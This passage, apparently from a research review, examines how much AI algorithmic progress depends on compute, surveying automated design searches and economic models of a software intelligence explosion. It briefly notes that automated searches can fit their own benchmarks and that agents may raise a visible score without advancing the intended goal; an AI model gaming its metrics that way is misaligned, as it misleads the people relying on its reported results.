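A developer could train the same Transformer with more compute each year, without changing the code, and still appear to make rapid algorithmic progress when measured against the LSTM. This is because the fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over dense Transformers stays at the assumed factor of 2. Rapid past progress relative to an old method therefore doesn't guarantee any future progress relative to today's methods.

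The figure of 352 has a similar weakness. It compares the Transformer with an LSTM that nobody improved after the mid-2010s and that nobody would have trained at that scale. Without the Transformer, researchers would presumably have kept working on recurrent networks, and xLSTM suggests they would have made progress.

Holding compute fixed gives a better measure of progress without larger training runs. Forethought does this with figures from the first version of the paper, which put the gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold as frontier compute grew. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, and the doubling time is about 13 months instead of 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer, so the rate since then has been much lower.

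### Two other small-scale measurements

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several changes in small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each model for 50,000 steps and measured the gain by how many steps it needed to match the baseline's final loss. They expected layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention to help at any size. They expected multi-query attention and sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, to help only at large scale.

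| Change | Gain at 50M | Gain at 110M | Change in loss at 50M | Change in loss at 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 | −0.074 | −0.044 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 | −0.074 | −0.144 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 | −0.143 | −0.255 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 | +0.047 | −0.007 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 | +0.087 | −0.124 |

The combined gain, usually quoted as about 3.5, fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. Taken at face value, this means the supposedly scale-invariant changes depend on scale too, and their gains shrink as models grow.

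Measured by loss, however, the combined changes helped the larger model more. Sparse attention also ended with a clearly lower loss than the larger baseline, yet its listed gain is below 1. That should be impossible under the stated method, since a model that beats the baseline's final loss must have matched it within the 50,000 steps. The experiment therefore supports the claim that some changes help small models, but it provides little evidence about trends because it covered only two sizes and used an inconsistent measure. Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts layers, and their models were too small to show the main benefits of multi-query and sparse attention, which come with long texts and heavy use.

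Neither of these experiments varied the training data. A set of runs published in September 2026 did, by combining seven model recipes with seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The runs used 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and the researchers compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts are not comparable. At 10^19 FLOP, newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain and newer data a 12-fold gain. Changing both gave about a 15-fold gain over the six years, compared with the 44-fold gain expected if the two gains multiplied.

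The gain of 3.7 leaves out the switch from LSTMs, because the oldest recipe was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer. Runs of this size also can't show the value of methods that keep very large runs stable, reduce the compute needed for long texts or speed up generation. The gain from data might grow in larger models, or it might shrink, as Mohri and colleagues' work on filtering suggests. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the creators of one newer dataset claim a gain of 10.

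Ho points out in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods cannot explain that improvement, but better data would.

### From "larger at scale" to "found only at scale"

Most of the measured gain from model design and training methods seems to depend on scale, though nobody knows the total. Josephson, who worked on the GPT-2 experiments, concludes that the largest advances required "large amounts of compute to develop and validate". Gundlach and colleagues say more cautiously that such innovations may be hard to identify in small runs.

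The evidence behind both claims supports the opposite conclusion for the Transformer, which is by far the largest item in the accounting. Josephson's team estimates its gain at 20 to 50, a range they took from the results in the original Transformer paper. One H100 could repeat all of that paper's published runs in little more than a day. The team's paper also says that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent innovations in smaller experiments, which is hard to reconcile with Josephson's conclusion.

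In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the modern Transformer showed a 7.9-fold gain at around 10^15 FLOP, over four times the largest gain from any single component. A team that saw only this result would have underestimated the gain at 2023 scale by a factor of about 200, if the extrapolation is right, but it would still have known which idea to pursue.

The best objection to this comparison is that it benefits from hindsight. The 2017-style Transformer may have had a gain over the LSTM of only about 2.2, not much more than the 1.87 from moving a normalization layer. A team with dozens of candidate ideas, some of which seemed to help only because their baselines were badly tuned, might well have ranked the Transformer in the middle. The Chinchilla rule would have ranked lower, since at 10^18 FLOP it barely differs from Kaplan's.

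That reply holds for a team that tests each idea at only one size. It is weaker for a team that fits a curve across several sizes for each idea, because the Transformer's steeper slope was already visible in models with under 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues needed about 12 hours for each full scaling run. Even if every run used all eight of their V100s, a team with the same chips could test 50 ideas in 25 days, not counting the time to write the code and tune the settings.

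But the fitted slope might not hold at larger scales. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that the ideas behind reasoning models could have come from small experiments, but that developers had to scale them up to learn whether they worked. This supports the part of Josephson's claim about validation, but there is still little evidence for the part about development.

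Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the software intelligence explosion, raised a similar objection. He argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than independent researchers have. That is true, and it may give the large companies an advantage. But a hundred H100s running for a week at 40% utilisation do about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/20,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. If experiments of that size are enough to identify the next large scale-dependent gain, the leading companies could run thousands of them with the compute needed to train one frontier model.

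The record includes only innovations that people found, so it doesn't rule out methods that help only at sizes far above those researchers normally test.

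## Deliberate searches for innovations with small models

In an automated search, a program tries hundreds or thousands of ideas and logs every result, including the failures, which the historical record leaves out. Researchers can then count the failures and check how many of the successes still help in larger models.

Most of these searches use the same loop. A program changes an existing design, trains a small model with the change, and compares the result with a baseline. If the change helps, later rounds build on it. At the end, researchers retrain the best designs at larger sizes. Older searches changed designs by random mutation, while recent ones use a language model to propose changes and write the code.

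### The Evolved Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) reports a search that started from copies of the 2017 Transformer and tried about 15,000 variants on English–German translation. The researchers had hoped to use a quicker test, such as a fraction of the data or very short runs, but found none that predicted results on the full task well enough. Instead they trained each variant for 60,000 steps and gave more training only to those that beat the average so far. More than 13,000 got no further training. The researchers then trained the best 20 in full and kept one.

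The search took 979 million training steps of about 4,000 tokens each. For a model with 61 million parameters, that is roughly 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the counting rule, nearly 40 times the total for the original Transformer paper's published runs. The figure quoted earlier for this search from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, 274,120 hours on eight P100s, seems more than ten times too high. At the speed of the machine used in 2017, the search would have taken about 19,000 hours. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) estimates that it cost up to $150,000. That paper's own search cost about $1,250 and gave slightly better results in three of four runs, so the choice of search method can matter more than the budget.

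The winning design beat the standard Transformer by 0.7 BLEU at 7 million parameters, 0.5 at about 61 million and 0.2 at about 210 million. In the later comparison by Tay and colleagues, it led only at the smallest size. Developers of large language models kept the standard design.

So and colleagues also ran smaller searches that started from random designs instead of the Transformer. After 6,000 models each, their best models averaged a perplexity of 5.23, compared with 4.75 for the standard Transformer and 4.50 for searches that started from it. They found nothing as good as the Transformer, even though attention was available as a ready-made part. This is one of the few direct tests of whether a blind search with small models could have found the Transformer, though 6,000 models is a tiny sample of the possible designs.

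### Primer

*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) built its search from smaller parts, such as addition and matrix multiplication. The search tried about 25,000 language models of around 35 million parameters, averaging 1.1 hours each on a TPU v2 (a Google AI chip). This took very roughly 10^21 FLOP at typical utilisation. Two changes produced most of the gain. One squares the output of the ReLU function in the feed-forward layers. The other blends each query, key and value with those of the two preceding tokens.

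At the model size used in the search, Primer needed at most about 59% of the standard Transformer's compute. The table compares the chip-hours needed at 537 million parameters by Primer, T5 (an established Google model), and a strengthened T5 that included SwiGLU and RMSNorm.

| Target | Original T5 | Strengthened T5 | Primer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5's final perplexity | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
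| Strengthened T5's final perplexity | – | 16,500 | 8,300 |

The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 4.2, 2 or 1.2, depending on the baseline and the target. It is larger for the harder target because a model of fixed size improves ever more slowly as it trains, so the baseline needs a lot of extra training to close even a small gap in loss. So and colleagues warn that researchers could exploit this by training the baseline for longer than necessary. When So's team chose the best model size for each compute budget, the curves for Primer and the Transformer were roughly parallel, which implies a constant gain.

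Their largest test, at 1.9 billion parameters, took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per full run, well over ten times the compute of the search. Primer used a third of the compute to match a Transformer similar to a small GPT-3. The search also made the feed-forward layers much wider, which helped a great deal at 35 million parameters but less in larger models, so they left that change out. The squared ReLU has had the most lasting use, for example in Nvidia's Nemotron-4 language models.

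### Lion

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched for a better optimizer by mutating a short program for AdamW. Each test took under 20 minutes on one TPU v2, and the whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days, or very roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but evaluated only about 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the rest duplicated earlier ones. The starting point mattered here too, since the best of more than two million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW.

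After removing redundant steps from the winning program, they got an optimizer called Lion:

u = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

m ← 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

θ ← θ − α × (u + λ × θ)

The symbols mean the same as in the formulas for Adam and AdamW. The sign function returns 1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay. Lion saves memory because it doesn't store Adam's average of squared gradients.

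Chen and colleagues found that as a search went on, its programs kept improving on the small test tasks but eventually got worse on a task about 500 times larger, a problem they call meta-overfitting. It began early in half of 50 searches. They therefore retested promising programs on a task ten times larger than the original, and sent only those that beat the baseline to one 100 times larger.

Even this did not guarantee a gain in large language models. Lion was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as AdamW for a model with 336 million parameters, and twice as fast for one with 731 million on one of the two datasets. Anyone extrapolating from these two models would have expected Lion's advantage to grow. But at 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, on a much larger dataset, its perplexity matched that of the baseline, Adafactor (a memory-saving relative of Adam). The change of dataset may explain this result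 better than model size. Chen and colleagues think that the sign function adds noise that improves performance on new examples, an effect that, as with SGD, is less of an advantage in large language models.

Lion did better on images, where it cut compute by up to a factor of 5. Google uses it to train a model that predicts clicks on search ads. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimizers, notes that a short rule like Lion is easier to analyse than an optimizer that is itself a neural network, but still needs careful checks across model sizes.

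### ASI-Arch

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system in which language models ran the search for improvements to DeltaNet. DeltaNet replaces ordinary attention with a fixed-size memory, as xLSTM does. One language model proposed each design and wrote the code, others fixed errors and analysed the results, and the system drew ideas from notes on about 100 papers.

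| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| First retest | 340 million | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 rated state of the art |
| Second retest | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 | average accuracy 0.07 to 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

By the counting rule, exploration took about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and each run in the second retest took about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Of all the designs, 76% beat the baseline, so probably the baseline was easy to beat or the first test was too lenient.

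For comparison, Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The five finalists gained an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search, but only 0.29 on six new benchmarks. Xu and colleagues take the second figure as evidence against overfitting. It does suggest that some of the gain is real, but the drop of more than half suggests that the search partly fitted its own benchmarks. Random variation could matter too. In the Tencent tests described earlier, the standard deviation between runs of similar size was 0.21 points, and Gated DeltaNet, which human researchers designed as an improvement on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it here.

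The finalists' perplexity on Wikipedia text is stronger evidence, since all five beat DeltaNet and at least narrowly beat Mamba2. However, Xu and colleagues compared the models after training them on equal amounts of text. The finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, so DeltaNet could have trained on 21% to 48% more text in the same time.

Most of the designs recombined known parts, such as gates and short convolutions. A language model classified the source of each idea, attributing about half to published papers and 10% to original thinking. Among the best 105 designs, the share attributed to original thinking was 6.6%.

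### The NanoGPT speed contest

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) reports that the best time fell from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under 3 minutes in May 2025, over 21 records. At 40% utilisation, even the slowest of these runs took less than 10^19 FLOP, about as much as training the big Transformer of 2017.

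The roughly 15-fold speed-up comes partly from using the chips more efficiently, and one record came entirely from a software upgrade, so the speed-up is not a compute-equivalent gain. The contest lists records but not failed attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate. Muon is its best-known product, and tests on larger models have since confirmed that it helps.

Zhao, Magka and colleagues turned 19 of the records into a test for AI agents. Each agent started from the previous record's code and tried to match the next record, with or without hints. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered. If one record took 10 minutes and the next took 8, an agent that reached 9 minutes would score 50%. Agents built on models from early 2025 did badly even with a detailed description of the change. The next project suggests that agents have improved a good deal since then.

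### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a project in which a coding agent improves the training code of a language model. The agent edits a file of about 630 lines, trains for five minutes on one GPU and keeps the change if the validation loss falls. At 40% utilisation, five minutes on an H100 uses about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

Fortune (2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements (about 3%). The agent worked on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model, and *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is a 1.12-fold speedup, or about 0.6% per change. The gain is small but respectable, because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand.

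The changes were mostly corrections and better settings. For example, the agent found that the code lacked a multiplier after query-key normalization, so attention was spread too thinly, and that the optimizer's settings could be improved. The larger model got faster with all 20 changes together, so at least some of them helped, but the joint test doesn't show which. Others may have been kept by luck. If 700 changes had no effect and the agent kept each one that beat the baseline by at least two standard deviations, it would still keep about 16.

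Some improvements may also depend on the five-minute limit. Garry's List reproduces a chart from another run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. The first was to halve the batch size, which allowed more updates in the time available. That is sensible for a short run on one GPU but could be the wrong choice for a run on thousands of chips.

Others have since applied the loop to post-training, faster text generation and finding attacks on models. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that this work mostly measures progress within a single research problem. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) adds held-out data to a Quran recitation task to test whether agents make progress on the intended goal or only improve the score they can see. Held-out data would also help with architecture searches, but the results would still need to be retested at larger scale.

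### Many refinements and no new Transformer

| Search | Trials | Gain in small models | Largest retest | Gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | 15,000 | 0.5 BLEU at 61 million parameters | about 220 million parameters | 0.2 BLEU |
| Primer | 25,000 | at least 1.7× at 35 million | 1.9 billion | 3×, against a plain baseline |
| Lion (language) | 20,000–30,000 per search | 1.5–1.6× at 336 million | 7.5 billion | no difference in perplexity |
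| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | up to 3 points at 20 million, in a later run | 1.3 billion | 0.07 to 0.97 points |
| Autoresearch | 700 | not given | 24 layers | 1.12× |

So far these searches have found useful refinements but nothing comparable to the Transformer. Primer came closest in small models. Its gain of at least 1.7 is not far below 2.2, the lowest estimate of a 2017-style Transformer's gain over the LSTM. But the Transformer's gain grows steeply with compute, while Primer's seems to be roughly constant when each model is the best size for its compute budget.

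Part of the reason is probably that the searches start from a strong design and reward each change for beating it straight away, which favours small corrections. A very different design might need several changes and new hyperparameters before it could compete. *OPTScientist* (2026), which looked for new optimizers, points out that a search free to write any code often produces invalid programs, while one with narrow rules mostly produces variants of known methods.

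These searches also choose designs at a single small size, which can't show whether a design's gain grows with model size or stays constant. Also training each promising candidate at two smaller sizes would help to distinguish these cases and would add little compute.

The retests can reveal a change that helped only small models, but they miss any that the search wrongly rejected, because researchers retest only the winners. In their search, So and colleagues accepted that the first hurdle might discard designs that become strong late in training. Retraining some rejected designs at a larger size would help estimate how often a search makes this mistake. For 100 of the 423 designs that ASI-Arch rejected in its first stage, a retest at 340 million parameters would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly as much as the exploration itself.

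## What the cases imply for idea-limited and compute-limited progress

Human research, like the automated searches, needs a source of designs and chips to test them on. Whether ideas or compute limit progress depends on how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, and several have applied the concept to AI research.

### Substitutes and complements

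Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate of algorithmic progress as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labour (human or automated) and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. F combines the two inputs into a single amount of research effort:

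F(K, L) = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how many times larger research effort becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with γ = 0.5.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Ceiling |
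|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

If researchers and compute are complements, extra researchers help at first but eventually run out of chips to test their ideas on. Enough thinking can always make up for the missing experiments if the two are substitutes.

The difference is crucial for a software intelligence explosion. Once AI systems can do the work of researchers, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so L grows along with A. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, and earlier estimates leave open whether it is. If σ is below 1, φ itself has to be greater than 1. If φ were that high, a fixed human staff would already be enough for an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

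### A year of experiments on 10^27 FLOP

Suppose a laboratory has 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments, about what 80,000 H100s can perform in a year at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training. So 10^27 FLOP a year is a modest budget for a leading company today.

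The table shows how many tests the budget allows, and how many each researcher gets if the laboratory has 1,000 human researchers or the equivalent of a million automated ones.

| Size of one test (FLOP) | A run of about that size | Tests a year | Tests for each of 1,000 researchers | Tests for each of a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | the big Transformer of 2017 | 100 million | 100,000 | 100 |
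| 10^23 | Moonshot's Moonlight | 10,000 | 10 | 1 for every 100 |
| 10^25 | half of GPT-4 | 100 | 1 for every 10 | 1 for every 10,000 |

Whether ideas or compute limit progress depends largely on how much compute a decisive test needs. If 10^19 FLOP is enough, human researchers could never use up the compute budget, so progress is limited by ideas. If a test takes 10^25 FLOP, most researchers spend the year waiting for compute, and adding more of them would hardly help. The answer also depends on the number of researchers, which automation could greatly increase. At 10^23 FLOP per test, the wait would be tolerable for a staff of 1,000, but a million automated researchers would face a severe compute shortage.

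Laboratories could test ideas in stages of increasing scale, trying 10 million ideas at 10^19 FLOP each, the best 1,000 at 10^23 and the best 10 of those at 10^25. Each stage takes 10^26 FLOP, so the whole process uses less than a third of the budget. Residual connections, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts layers would all have passed the first stage, given reasonable settings and enough text. The process would miss good ideas that look useless at 10^19 FLOP, and nobody knows how many of these there are.

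### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what AI companies actually bought. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies respond by buying only slightly more compute per employee, the two are complements, and if they buy a lot more, they are substitutes. For a company that minimises its costs, the model gives

log(K / L) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

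so σ is the slope of a fitted line. The data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes 27 observations, each for one company in one year, according to the paper (the date ranges add up to only 25).

The slope is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. But this version treats all research compute alike, even though researchers may need larger experiments as the largest models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of experiments near frontier size:

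E = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for extrapolation from smaller runs, so x is 1,000 if a run a thousandth the size of the frontier is as informative as a full one. A frontier experiment has become more expensive relative to a researcher, because training runs have grown faster than compute has become cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra frontier experiments.

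So the answer changes from one extreme to the other depending on how an experiment is defined, and the data can't show which definition is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge in a footnote, this assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the second version. That makes its estimate of how companies trade experiments against staff hard to trust. Training compute also appears on both sides of the fitted equation, so the close fit (an R² of 0.98) is partly automatic.

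The one-third ratio looks wrong. Epoch AI traces the figures to documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure was spread over several years, so Epoch AI counts $2 billion for 2024. It estimates that only about $0.5 billion of the combined $5 billion went to final training runs. The remaining $4.5 billion is about nine times that amount, whereas the ratio assumes a third. This error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

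The other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, many wages come from job postings, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guesswork. With only the data from 2020 onwards, the first estimate falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with complements (σ below 1). A different way of calculating compute prices gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but in their theory it matters whether σ is above or below 1. In practice the difference may be small, since with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still allows research effort to grow about 300-fold before it reaches the ceiling. The second estimate stays near or below zero in every variation, but every variation also has the flaw behind that estimate.

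### Reasons to think compute need not bind

Tom Davidson argues against a hard limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He is replying to an argument that takes σ from American manufacturing, where one estimate is 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, that value implies AI software could never improve more than about 6 times as fast as today, however many brilliant researchers worked on it.

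Davidson finds such a low ceiling implausible. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers who think very fast might do this in days.

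He also says abundant labour could make better use of fixed compute by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early, making the code more efficient and extrapolating from smaller runs. Some evidence suggests that AI systems are getting better at choosing what to try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a comparison by Anthropic in which its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In Karpathy's autoresearch run, about 3% of the experiments produced an improvement. Doubling this rate would produce as many improvements as doubling the compute.

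More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near frontier size matter, and that frontier training runs keep growing. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress should then have slowed over the past decade, but it has not. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run has fallen throughout that time. On recent figures, runs grow about fivefold a year and the supply of chips 3.3-fold, so that number falls by about a third every year.

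This is a good argument against the claim that researchers need a fixed number of frontier experiments. It is weaker if most of the measured progress comes from the Transformer's lead over the LSTM, which would keep growing for years without any new discoveries.

Barnett's catalogue is more direct evidence for extrapolation, since the compute behind published innovations grew only half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. The factor x, which Whitfill and Wu treat as fixed, therefore seems to have been rising. But the catalogue does not cover the tests that companies ran before adopting those innovations, and these tests may have stayed much closer to frontier size.

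Davidson allows that compute may eventually become a bottleneck, but he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so bottlenecks would hardly matter until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. His later paper with Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that if AI systems fully automate AI research, there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. If effective compute now grows about 15-fold a year (5 times from hardware and spending, 3 times from algorithms), a 100,000-fold increase is a little over four years of progress, so the two sets of odds are roughly compatible.

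### Reasons to think it does

Josephson, who noted that "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, thinks that tests of this size probably give enough signal to identify scale-dependent innovations without constant frontier runs. The compute needed for these tests does not tightly limit the leading companies while people do the research. If each test takes a week on a hundred H100s, the laboratory in the example could run about 40,000 a year, or 40 for each of its 1,000 researchers. With a million automated researchers, it could run only one test a year for every 25 of them.

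His own evidence for the importance of scale is limited, because his team classified methods as scale-dependent partly by which models had adopted them. A method that appears only in large models may need scale to be useful, or its developers may have had no reason to use it in small ones.

Company budgets provide firmer evidence that experiments are valuable. As Denain and Wu found, final training runs take only 10–23% of spending on research and development compute at the three companies they studied. Epoch AI compares that compute with other costs, in millions of dollars:

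| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | All expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | under 2,900 | 9,700 |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 142 | 48 | 314 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 183 | 72 | 312 |

The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections, and the $2.9 billion includes other costs that Epoch AI could not separate from staff costs.

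These shares give a rough estimate of how much each input contributes to research effort. If a company minimises its costs, and doubling both inputs doubles research effort, then a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Compute is about 75% of MiniMax's combined spending on compute and staff. Near the current mix, doubling its compute would raise research effort by about 68%, while doubling its staff would raise it by about 19%. The true difference could be larger or smaller, because the compute figure includes final training runs and the staff figure includes people who do no research.

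By this measure, progress is already more compute-limited than idea-limited, at least for small changes. But we can't tell from the spending shares whether there is a ceiling. A company would also spend most of its money on compute if compute were an excellent substitute for labour and had become very cheap. Distinguishing the two cases requires seeing how the shares change when prices change, which again raises the problem of what counts as an experiment.

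*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests better tests. A laboratory could randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare the results. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Nobody has published results from any of these tests.

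### Scale-dependent gains with compute held fixed

Forethought argues in its 2026 notes that if most past gains grew with compute, this could be evidence either that progress would slow once compute stopped growing or that it would not.

The simpler, pessimistic reading is that future progress will resemble past progress, which was slower at fixed compute than the usual estimates suggest. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would then start from a lower rate of progress than most models of an intelligence explosion assume.

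On the optimistic reading, future progress may not resemble past progress. Forethought groups methods into pools, each worth exploring only once training runs reach a certain size. Researchers have had years to search the pools for small runs but little time to search those that today's compute has opened. The newest pools might hold far more than the old ones did. An explosion that began after training runs had grown to 10^32 FLOP could draw on many methods that are no use at 10^27. Later discoveries can also be worth more, since a method that gives a gain of 3 today might give 100 when training runs are much larger.

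One difficulty for the optimistic reading is that the methods most likely to remain undiscovered are also the ones that take the most compute to find. If small experiments reveal most scale-dependent gains, as they would have for the Transformer, researchers could already have found many of the methods that work at today's scale, and fewer should remain. If small experiments don't reveal them, many may remain, but each test takes a lot of compute. At 10^25 FLOP per test, the laboratory in the example could run only 100 a year. Very large gains would make this less of a problem, because one run would be enough to notice a gain of 100.

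*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives another reason not to extrapolate from the past. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they would look for methods that make better use of what they had, as academic laboratories do now. The NanoGPT contest, which fixes the hardware, is a small example of such a search. It is unknown whether this kind of search could find another gain as large as the Transformer's.

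### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026), Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

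The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) raises the score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by e has the same effect. The condition then holds if one more point of ECI raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

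To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about 4 times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a 4-fold gain would come to only about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over those 16 points.

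They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, for which they list several estimates. The table shows the recalculated threshold for each estimate, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
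| 1.5× | pretraining, small scale | 42% |
| 2.5× | pretraining, frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | pretraining, the value they use | 15% |
| 10× | all stages of training | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough, but at the lowest, which may be closest to progress on fixed compute, the feedback is far too weak. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had risen 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the estimated return to research and raise the threshold.

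The condition applies only to the present, and a shortage of experimental compute could weaken the feedback later. Few models describe how that would happen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, counts only the compute that runs automated researchers and leaves experiments to future work. But automated researchers and experiments compete for the same chips, so a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has less compute left to test their ideas.

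Cheap experiments don't guarantee progress either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which agents tried to speed up NanoGPT training. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while spending on human labour kept bringing returns. A three-minute run on eight H100s costs less than a dollar at $2 per chip-hour. The agents could have afforded many more runs, so they probably ran out of good ideas before they ran short of compute.
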